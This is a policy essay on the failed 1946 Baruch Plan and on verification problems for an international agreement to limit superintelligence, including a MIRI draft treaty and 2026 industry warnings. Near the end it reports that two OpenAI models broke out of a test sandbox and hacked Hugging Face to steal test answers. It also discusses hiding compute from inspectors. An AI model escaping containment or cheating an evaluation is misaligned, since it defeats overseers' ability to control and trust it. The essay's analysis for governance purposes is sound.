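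If Craig and Radchenko are right, better relations between the United States and the Soviet Union when the bomb arrived would have made little difference, because the bomb would have damaged them anyway. That would be bad news for AI, which might also damage relations between governments just when they need to cooperate. But mistrust between the two countries had been growing since early 1945, months before Hiroshima, so the bomb cannot explain all of it. And if both governments believed that partial cooperation was useless, they were wrong, since both later found partial measures such as the hotline and the test ban worth having.

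### Confusion and the veto

Vannevar Bush complained to Stimson in November 1945 that he had never taken part in anything "so completely unorganized or so irregular" as American atomic policymaking. When Stimson presented his proposal to the Cabinet in September 1945, some of those present thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb. Byrnes didn't keep powerful members of Congress informed of his diplomacy, and they then undermined it.

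Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and soon regretted it. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and appointed friends who knew little about atomic energy as his advisers. The scientists who understood the subject best spent much of 1946 lobbying over whether civilians or soldiers should run the American programme, a separate question that Congress did not settle until August.

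Baruch then staked the negotiations on removing the veto over punishments. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann objected that this would achieve very little, because if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would collapse with or without a veto. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, made the same point in September 1946. He argued that once a treaty was in force, "the question of veto becomes meaningless", because the other signatories could respond to a violation however they liked, including by going to war.

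Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was strategically irrelevant. They suggest that Baruch had stressed its importance to the public so often that he left himself little room to compromise.

The critics were right about military power, but the veto still had some value to the Soviet Union. Most members of the United Nations were closer to Washington than to Moscow, and without a veto in the way they could have made an attack on the Soviet Union look like law enforcement. The United States had less to lose, because it could have accepted the veto and still responded to cheating just as well. Accepting it might have embarrassed Gromyko, but he would still have demanded that the Americans give up their bombs first, and Stalin would still have been building his own.

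### Several sufficient causes

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that more than one cause was enough to produce it. Both governments lacked commitment, their interests conflicted in many parts of the world, and nobody had a safe way to move from an American monopoly to inspected control. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved the talks.

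Better diplomacy can make little difference when other obstacles are likely to block an agreement anyway. Suppose that Soviet reluctance had a 90% chance of blocking an agreement, American reluctance an 80% chance and poor diplomacy a 50% chance, and that these obstacles were independent. The chance of an agreement would then have been 1% (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5), and perfect diplomacy would have raised it only to 2%.

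| Obstacles removed | Chance of agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Poor diplomacy | 2% |
| Soviet reluctance | 10% |
| Soviet and American reluctance | 50% |

In the table's illustrative numbers, perfect diplomacy would have raised the chance of success only from 1% to 2%. But the real obstacles were not independent. Zaidi and Dafoe think the difficulty of designing a safe transition helped cause both the confusion and the lack of support. Solving that problem might therefore have weakened several obstacles at once and improved the odds by more than the table suggests. They also acknowledge that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

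Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post that applies the episode to superintelligence, concludes that even the best people, negotiating in the best faith, may achieve nothing. That may be true, but 1946 is a poor example, because by the middle of that year both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

### What might have changed the outcome

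Zaidi and Dafoe list five changes that might have made control possible. They call these distant counterfactuals because each would have required a very different world.

One is a Soviet Union willing to accept a junior position. The historian Vladislav Zubok speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors "might have chosen a more accommodating course toward the United States". When Stalin did die, in March 1953, his successors helped end the Korean War but carried on with the hydrogen bomb. By then, however, they had inherited a working arsenal, which may be harder to give up than a weapon not yet built.

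The two countries might also have had fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia, either because the Soviets were less expansionist or because the Americans minded Soviet expansion less. This would have removed much of their reason for wanting bombs, but it would have required a different settlement of the Second World War.

A third possibility is parity in both nuclear and conventional forces, which would have made it easier to find a bargain that required equal sacrifices from both sides. Later history gives this some support, since the superpowers negotiated SALT after the Soviet Union had largely caught up in long-range missiles. But parity led them to limit their arsenals rather than hand them to an international authority.

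Policymakers might instead have cared far more about the long-term danger of an arms race. Advocates of control can try to persuade officials to do so. Stimson did change his mind, but an agreement would have required the same change in both Washington and Moscow, and there is no sign that Stalin was open to persuasion.

The last counterfactual is that the United States successfully attacked the Soviet programme or coerced the Soviet Union in some other way. It was in a poor position to try. It had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, its planners did not know where many of the targets were, and the Soviet army would probably have overrun much of Europe in response. Even success would have produced American domination, which the other powers might not have recognised as international control.

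None of the five is a better-drafted treaty, which supports the realists' claim that the obstacles were political and strategic. But some of those obstacles, such as Stalin's personality and the borders of 1945, are not permanent features of international politics.

### What one failure can prove

Realists often infer from the failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan that states will never accept international control of a decisive technology. Some advocates of control partly agree. ControlAI writes that the plan's failure shows how strongly countries resist giving up sovereignty, even when doing so would be in humanity's best interest.

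One failure is weak evidence that something is impossible. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that international control is impossible, and that if it is possible, each attempt has some chance of success. The table shows how confident that person should be that control is impossible after one attempt fails.

| Chance of success if control is possible | Confidence that it is impossible, after one failure |
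|---|---|
| 80% | 83% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 1% | 50% |

The failure of 1946 is good evidence against the view that international control is easy, but it barely weakens the view that control is possible but very difficult. The stronger the obstacles specific to 1946 were, the less we can learn from the failure about other cases, because the talks would have failed even if control were generally achievable. A realist who says that Stalin would never have agreed to anything therefore undermines the claim that the episode is evidence about states in general.

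The atomic talks were the most serious attempt at international control, but they are only part of the realists' evidence. No state has ever handed a decisive weapon to an international authority, which is what a theory about anarchy would predict.

Advocates of control make a different mistake when they describe 1946 as a near miss. The plan became official American policy, and ten of the twelve governments on the Commission voted for it. This proves that a government can propose a radical scheme that many people would have thought absurd a few years earlier, but not that the scheme was close to taking effect. The government that proposed it had largely lost interest by the middle of the year, and the ten votes could not make up for the missing Soviet one.

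The idea that better timing would have helped is more plausible. An approach to Moscow before August 1945 would have preceded Stalin's crash programme. But the Soviet Union already had a smaller bomb project, and Roosevelt and Churchill had rejected Bohr's advice to make such an approach. Craig and Radchenko believe that Truman was at first more willing to cooperate with Moscow than Roosevelt had been at the end of his life. If so, the best opportunity came between April and July 1945, when the bomb was still a secret and almost nobody in Washington had thought seriously about international control. When Truman met Stalin at Potsdam in July, he avoided telling him clearly about the bomb.

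### Rendall on lock-in

Matthew Rendall argues in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (Rendall, 2026) that waiting for better conditions has its own drawback. "Macrosecuritisation" means persuading people around the world to treat something as a threat to all of them that justifies extraordinary measures. Rendall, who also co-wrote the triple-risk paper, builds on the work of the late Nathan Sears.

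When nuclear weapons were new, people disagreed about whether they threatened humanity's existence. In a summary of the article, Rendall writes that Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built alliances and defence policies around the bomb, which made it hard to remove. This is an example of the *Collingridge dilemma*, in which a technology becomes harder to control as people come to understand its effects.

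Rendall also explains why a dangerous technology stays in place. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars less frequent but would make one far more destructive. The people alive now get most of the benefit, while much of the risk falls on other countries and later generations. If the yearly risk of nuclear war is 1%, a president who serves for four years faces a risk of about 4%, but the risk over a century is 63%. Each president can reasonably hope to leave office before a nuclear war happens, and so can the next one.

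Surveys suggest that voters don't consciously make this calculation. Rendall cites evidence that many Americans and Russians think nuclear war could well kill them but do not name it among their country's biggest problems. They see it as a distant danger they can do nothing about.

Lock-in is not absolute. South Africa dismantled its small arsenal around 1990, and the superpowers scrapped most of their warheads after the Cold War. But the five countries that had nuclear weapons in 1968 still have them.

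Rendall is less sure that the argument applies to AI. Nuclear weapons pose a risk for as long as they exist, whereas many people think that solving alignment would end the danger from superintelligence. Rendall replies that alignment may be a long and messy process, and that a solution might not last. He borrows an image from Yudkowsky and Soares, in which AI companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings more money, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top. Someone who cares little about the future will always be tempted to climb another rung.

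If Rendall is right, governments have a strong reason to act before a consensus forms. His history also shows how hard that is, since the lack of a consensus was one reason the atomic plans failed in 1946.

### Which causes carry over to AI

Some causes of the failure were specific to the 1940s. China's government may not be as determined to build superintelligence as Stalin was to build a bomb. The American lead is also much smaller. China is months behind, whereas the Soviet Union had nothing comparable to the American bomb. By Zaidi and Dafoe's reasoning about parity, a smaller lead should make a fair bargain easier to find. But Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues (2022) in which a technology race is especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched, so the small gap could also make an agreement more urgent.

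Boudreaux and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw a benefit in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an understanding of what would make AI development stable. Loss of control over AI would threaten both the United States and China from the start, but this shared vulnerability can make an agreement possible only if both governments believe the risk is real, as Truman and Stalin both accepted that the bomb worked.

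The problem of fairness carries over almost unchanged. Hatz cites a warning from Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. That objection would apply to MacAskill's convention, in which the United States would still be "calling the shots", and to any plan that stopped everyone while American companies were ahead.

Domestic confusion will probably recur too. Elections, departmental rivalry and leaks are not unique to atomic energy, and private companies add another group with interests to defend.

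Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, want to drop the nuclear comparison, which they argue inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular uses of AI. Hatz answers that even the differences can be informative, because they can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, writes that a structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that poses serious and widespread risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and depends on physical assets that outsiders can monitor. Today's largest training runs fit this description better than the small models that anyone can download.

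The structural obstacle of 1946 could remain even with better leaders and friendlier relations. Each government would have to reveal enough to reassure the other without making itself easier to attack, and neither could risk falling behind while the agreement came into force.

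## Whether control can be verified and entered safely

States must reveal enough to show they are complying, but not so much that they endanger their security. This has blocked many agreements besides the Baruch Plan. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the *transparency-security trade-off* and think it is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their arms.

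### Why states refuse inspections

Military spending was about 2.2% of world output in 2016. Rivals could save much of that money by negotiating the outcome they would otherwise reach by arming. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, doesn't fully explain why rivals fail to do this, because a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors look, and if the inspections are good enough, neither side has to trust the other.

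Inspectors who search a military base for banned weapons also learn how strong its forces are and how to attack it, and some of them may be spies.

The model has two states, one that may arm and one that watches it. In each period the watching state either offers a settlement or takes a costly step such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up. The other state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to accept the offer, and may then try to arm in secret. Monitors can miss cheating but never raise a false alarm. Admitting them makes cheating easier to detect but may also improve the watching state's chances in a war.

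An agreement therefore has to meet a *transparency requirement*, that monitoring is good enough to deter cheating, and a *security requirement*, that it does not reveal so much that the watching state would rather attack than keep the bargain. Leaving out the cost of arming and the lower value of future gains, a state will not cheat if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that monitors catch an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the reward for complying, and G is how much better off the state would be with the new weapon than if it were caught. A cheat loses the reward by getting caught, but also by succeeding, because the weapon then becomes known. If G is four times S, monitoring has to be this good:

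| Chance that a secret attempt succeeds in one period | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 16% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 20% | 75% |

Suppose any inspections that could catch more than half of all attempts to cheat would also reveal enough to make a surprise attack on the inspected state worthwhile. The states can still reach an agreement if an attempt to cheat has a 5% or 10% chance of success. At 20%, no level of inspection both deters cheating and keeps the inspected state safe.

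The model implies that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The watching state would learn of a violation at once and could respond as it would have without a treaty. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results also hold when both states can arm. For an agreement on AI, finding inspection methods that reveal few other secrets may therefore matter more than reducing the temptation to cheat.

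The trade-off is worse for some weapons and countries than for others. Inspectors can check a ban on producing bomb material by visiting a few large plants, but a ban on turning that material into bombs is much harder to check because a state could do the work quickly at any of its military bases. Inspections also expose fewer secrets in an open society, since its press has already published much of what inspectors would learn.

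### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein's government had no weapons to hide but feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to organise its overthrow. Without those inspections, the United States had little reason to believe that Iraq had disarmed. Iraq had concealed most of its biological programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War, until Saddam's son-in-law defected, so American analysts in 2002 were not surprised by the lack of direct evidence. The United States invaded the next year.

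Another explanation is that Iraq saw little point in full disclosure because it doubted that Washington would ever lift sanctions. If this doubt was the greater obstacle, inspections that exposed fewer secrets would not have removed it.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they would have revealed how weak those forces were. France insisted on inspections to be sure that Germany remained militarily inferior. The great powers did limit battleship building, which their spies could monitor without permission. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself. The superpowers accepted inspectors only in the rare cases where they thought the secrets at risk were minor.

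These rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in some very expensive arms races, but this does not show that it caused 40% of all arming. The interwar and Cold War rivals also had deep political conflicts that even perfect inspections would not have settled.

### Telling civilian from military use

Vaynman and another political scientist later compared 24 kinds of weapons and weapon platforms to find out why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They used two measures. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military use of the technology from civilian use, and *integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses look alike, and a close look reveals many secrets unrelated to the agreement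 when the technology is widely used.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since about 1970: the best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

A technology can move from one category to another. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on long-range missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites. American analysts could now tell the two apart, so the United States stopped asking for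 inspections, and the SALT agreements followed.

AI as a whole belongs with drones and cyber weapons. The same model can help a company write software and help an army plan an attack, and businesses and governments use AI for many other tasks. The comparison covered weapons but not components such as microprocessors, so it is only an indirect guide to controlling AI chips.

Most plans for control would limit only the training of the largest models, which makes the problem more like nuclear control. Outsiders can see a large data centre, but they cannot easily tell whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would have to go inside. Governments have accepted such visits to nuclear plants, where inspectors learn little about the rest of the armed forces or the economy. Governments may be less willing to admit foreign inspectors to data centres that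 also hold commercial, medical or military data.

### Who shows their cards first

The order of steps was also a problem in 1946. Baruch's plan put the survey of Soviet resources first and the disposal of American bombs last.

Henry Wallace objected to this in a letter to Truman that became public in September 1946. The Soviet Union, he wrote, held only two cards: the Americans did not know how far its atomic research had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. Washington, he said, was asking it to show both cards before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating. Wallace thought Americans would have refused such terms. He wanted an agreement that fixed in advance when, or in return for what, the United States would disclose its information and destroy its bombs.

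The survey would have been dangerous for the Soviet Union as well as unfair, because it might have shown American war planners where their targets were while only the United States had the bomb. But Gromyko's sequence, in which the United States would destroy its bombs before inspections began, was no safer for Washington. If the Soviet Union had then refused inspections, the United States would have given up its main means of countering the Soviet army and received nothing in return.

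Small steps can reduce this problem. Suppose an agreement would be worth 20 to each side once complete, but a side that met all its obligations first would lose 100 if the other then backed out. It should go first only if it is at least 83% sure that the other side will follow through. Now suppose that both divide their obligations into ten equal steps and take turns, and that a partner who means to back out does so at the first opportunity. The side that goes first now risks only 10 and needs to be just 33% sure.

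Bush's staged plan of 1945 relied on this principle, but some obligations are hard to divide. A government that has revealed the site of its only bomb factory to a rival cannot take that information back, whatever happens at the next stage.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which addresses these problems for AI through a draft treaty.

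The United States and China would lead a coalition that aimed to include every country. The two would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would act by consensus. Each could also veto decisions of the technical body that ran the agreement day to day. Scher and colleagues give the two leading AI powers a veto over almost everything because they think the agreement should reflect where power lies, whereas Baruch had wanted to remove the great powers' veto over punishments. Taiwan could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

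The coalition would limit training compute, counted in operations. The figure 10²⁴ is a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

| Size of training run, in operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

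Developers also could not use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. The limits are deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the agreement would have prohibited it. Scher and colleagues compare this to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

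To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips were. The draft measures computing power in units of one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Owners could keep their chips, though some might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

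Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is easier than it sounds, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest features. Members of the coalition would not normally sell AI chips to countries outside it.

Inside the data centres, inspectors would need to distinguish training from *inference*, which means running a finished model. Training requires much faster connections between chips, so an operator limited to slow cables could run existing models but not train large new ones. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure electricity use and repeat some of the declared work to check the results. If inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

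The agreement would restrict research as well, because better methods would let developers train more capable models on the same chips. It would ban research on better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Researchers could still work on particular applications, such as drug discovery. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies, and that perhaps only hundreds of them are critical to frontier development.

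Any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But the draft requires consensus for approval, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then depend on its own intelligence agencies, which the draft encourages to make independent checks.

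Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. If a country persisted, members could take further measures to disrupt its work, which would be easier because the chips would be in known places. The restrictions might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems.

### What the inspectors would learn

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the draft's weakest point is that a register of chip clusters is also a list of targets. Moving chips into fewer buildings would make them easier to destroy. The list adds less risk for the largest data centres, which intelligence agencies can already find by their size and electricity use. The United States and China would also be giving each other similar lists, whereas in 1946 only the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its sites to a rival with atomic bombs.

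Chatham House's doubt that China would give outsiders access to model weights is less of a problem for this draft than for some others. The technical body could demand weights only for models trained in the monitored range, and those models would be far smaller than a country's best existing systems. Inspectors could see the code and data for those runs but could not take storage devices away.

Military and intelligence computers are a harder case. The draft would allow more automated monitoring there and fewer visits by foreigners. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that unequal treatment might seem unfair and weaken the agreement. This exception would also give a government that wanted to cheat an obvious place to do it.

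Better technology could ease the trade-off. If chips could securely report what kind of work they were doing, inspectors would not need to check them in person. The draft cites an estimate that developing chips that could resist tampering by a capable state would take two to five years. Until then, inspectors would have to check the chips in person, or operators would have to turn them off.

The draft also has a fairer order of steps than Baruch's plan, because the United States and China would register their chips and stop large training runs at the same time. However, the two would give up different things, since the United States would lose the benefit of its lead, as Scher and colleagues admit, and China would lose the chance to overtake it.

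One proposal is to begin with measures that build confidence and openness, and add stricter ones as political support grows. Governments could also register chips in stages, starting with clusters above 100,000 H100s in the first ten days and moving to those above 10,000 in the next thirty. This would give inspectors time to improve their methods, but it would also give anyone cheating more time to hide small clusters.

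### Hidden data centres

How much a government could do with hidden chips depends on how many it could hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of 10,000 H100s, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. They calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their top speed, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years for 10²⁴. The times for larger clusters at the same speed are listed below.

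| Hidden H100s | Chance that others would find them | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Low | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Fairly high | 1 day | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Very high | 3 hours | 12 days |

A cluster of 1,000 chips that escaped detection could therefore break the draft's main limit in under two weeks. It would need about three years to reach 10²⁶ operations, and in that time a whistleblower might come forward or an informer might notice the electricity bill. So verification is much more reliable if a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ operations than if it needs 10²⁴.

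Delay makes hidden chips a bigger problem. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If 1% of new chips always went missing, the computing power lost each quarter would grow at the same rate. Scher and colleagues reject monitoring only new chips for a similar reason. Old chips may soon be a small share of the world's total, but the danger depends on the absolute amount of unmonitored computing power.

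### Better methods and the compute limit

The compute needed for a dangerous model is also falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability drops by about two-thirds each year. Single inventions can bring sudden jumps in efficiency. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

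Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Kaplan wrote that outsiders had typically overestimated the training compute and that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities.

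backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. One reply warned that covert projects would be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Another pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, and that the largest may have used more.

A run of 10²⁶ operations would still be a hundred times the draft's limit, so the agreement would have prohibited training on that scale in 2026. But the limit would not protect anyone for long if training methods kept improving. The table shows how soon 10²⁴ operations could be enough to train a model that needs 10²⁶ today.

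| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until 10²⁴ operations are enough |
|---|---|
| Five-sixths | 2.6 |
| Two-thirds | 4.2 |
| One-third | 11 |
| One-tenth | 44 |

At the rate of progress the draft cites, the limit would last about four years, but the draft seeks a halt that could last decades. It therefore considers the ban on research necessary, although it describes such bans as normally a bad idea. If the ban slowed progress to 10% a year, the limit could last more than 40 years.

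It is much less certain that a ban could do this. A group trying to invent a new kind of AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues admit such work would be hard to detect. They also say the agreement would not withstand a new approach to AI that needed far less compute.

If progress continued anyway, the coalition could lower its limits. The head of the technical body could do this immediately for thirty days, but keeping the lower limits longer would require the Council's agreement. But lower limits would be harder to enforce, because 100 hidden H100s could perform 10²² operations in little more than a day. Inspectors would eventually have to check small businesses and perhaps home computers, which Scher and colleagues say would be morally undesirable even if it were possible.

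### Other things to measure

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do than how much compute goes into them, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A better training method lowers the loss even if the compute stays the same, so a limit on loss would cover progress that a limit on compute misses. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

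Loss has a different weakness because it leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model improves by practising tasks. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites Kaplan's data on three Claude models that had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone could encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may bring its own safety risks. The draft agreement avoids this loophole by also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning.

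Anthropic proposes combining measures of what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to developing new systems. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes. This approach would give a fuller picture than a count of operations, but foreign evaluators with that much access would learn much that a government might want to keep secret.

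In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies record everything their chips do, so that auditors can check what share of computing goes into making AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%. They think a basic audit would be too easy to cheat, but that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6%. Even that error could matter, because if a company with the computing power of a million H100s could misreport 6% of it, the equivalent of 60,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in under three weeks.

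### Models that do AI research

The draft mainly restricts training. It lets people run existing models in monitored data centres because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running those models could do little to advance superintelligence. They warned that limits on training would no longer be enough once a model could automate a large part of AI research, because it could then be used to search for methods that need less compute.

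By December 2026 this was a more immediate concern. Kaplan wrote that developers must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", in which AI systems build better AI systems with nobody in control. To prevent it, inspectors would have to know what people were using models for, as well as whether anyone was training a new one. They would need to see some of the work itself, including that of companies and armed forces, which would make the trade-off between transparency and security much more severe.

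Scher and colleagues expect such monitoring to be far harder than checking for training runs, and perhaps impossible, so they want governments to act before these models exist. They thought their agreement would have been technically sufficient when they published it, but conceded that neither the United States nor China was yet worried enough to sign it.

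## Whether fear of AI can move governments

Many advocates of international control accept that governments are not yet worried enough to agree to it, but expect this to change as the danger becomes harder to ignore. The best test of that expectation so far came in 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies publicly asked for a slowdown and, two weeks later, the American and Chinese presidents discussed the risks of AI.

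### Public pressure in 1945 and 1946

Zaidi and Dafoe describe two conditions that help radical proposals get a serious hearing. One is a technology so spectacularly disruptive that politicians will consider a wider range of policies. The other is a sense of rupture in international affairs, which makes people more willing to try something new.

Both conditions held in 1945. Many people expected the next major war to destroy cities and kill millions, and because the bomb had arrived so quickly, they expected further advances to come just as quickly. The Second World War had also convinced many that ordinary politics had failed, and governments were already setting up new bodies such as the United Nations. Even so, the United Nations Charter placed no duties on states as intrusive as those in the atomic plans, and diplomats considered nothing similar for any other weapon in the 1940s.

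Scientists turned this mood into political pressure. Between October and December 1945 about thirty of them went to Washington to build support, and their movement reached the public through interviews, articles and radio talks. Domestic pressure led Truman to commit the United States to the principle of international control before Byrnes had tried to get anything from Moscow in return.

The scientists had much less influence over what happened next. After meeting some of them in August 1946, Kennan reported that they were politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist". When Truman chose Baruch to represent the United States, the scientists were unhappy but could not respond effectively, because none of them belonged to the president's inner circle.

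The public did not firmly support radical control either. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought the country could not keep it for long. Polls in October found that 67% favoured an agreement among the major powers never to use atomic bombs, but only 17% favoured international control through the Security Council.

Fear of the bomb had strengthened the case for international control, but fear of the Soviet Union, which grew after the spy scandal of February 1946, weakened it. By October 1947 about 60% of Americans thought the Soviet Union was already making atomic bombs in quantity, nearly two years before its first test. In a poll that year, a majority thought the bomb made war less likely but were also willing to start an atomic war.

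### The warnings from AI companies

In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found security flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

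A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that once AI systems automated AI research, the systems' abilities might grow faster than people could understand or control. They said competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

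akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list from the first day, counted 1,134 signatories, of whom 867 gave their names. The total passed 1,300 within about a week. Amodei signed, as did Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a tally that puts the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, and notes that Elon Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing. The signatories were therefore a small minority of the workforce, but many held senior posts, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

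Nate Soares thought the statement was much too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a modest or an overwhelming chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. He also doubted that security measures and oversight could restrain a self-improving superintelligence. Other critics saw even the groundwork for an agreement as a step towards international tyranny.

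thezvi defends the vague wording because it let people sign without agreeing on how large the risk was or when to act. This made the statement more popular but also less informative. It shows that many people who build AI want the option of slowing down, and leaves open how many would accept an international authority with the power to make them do it.

On 12 September Amodei went further in an essay, summarised in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He asked companies to slow down together and accept outside scrutiny, and he wanted democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with authoritarian powers such as China. Anthropic would admit outside evaluators whether or not its rivals did. Sam Altman and Musk agreed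 with his concerns the same day, and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft indicated support. Altman said he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns.

These executives had more power than the scientists of 1945 because they controlled the technology. They also knew more about it than the government did. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told them, "I don't see what you see in the lab," whereas Groves had won arguments by pointing to secrets his critics did not know. But the executives' commercial interests made it easier to question their motives.

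*Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (MPR News, 2026) reports that Sacks told the companies to slow down if they thought it necessary and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He is right that each company can slow its own work. But a company that slows alone may lose its place to a less careful one, and the companies may well need permission to slow down together, because an agreement among competitors to do so could break competition law. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei had asked Washington for an antitrust waiver for this reason.

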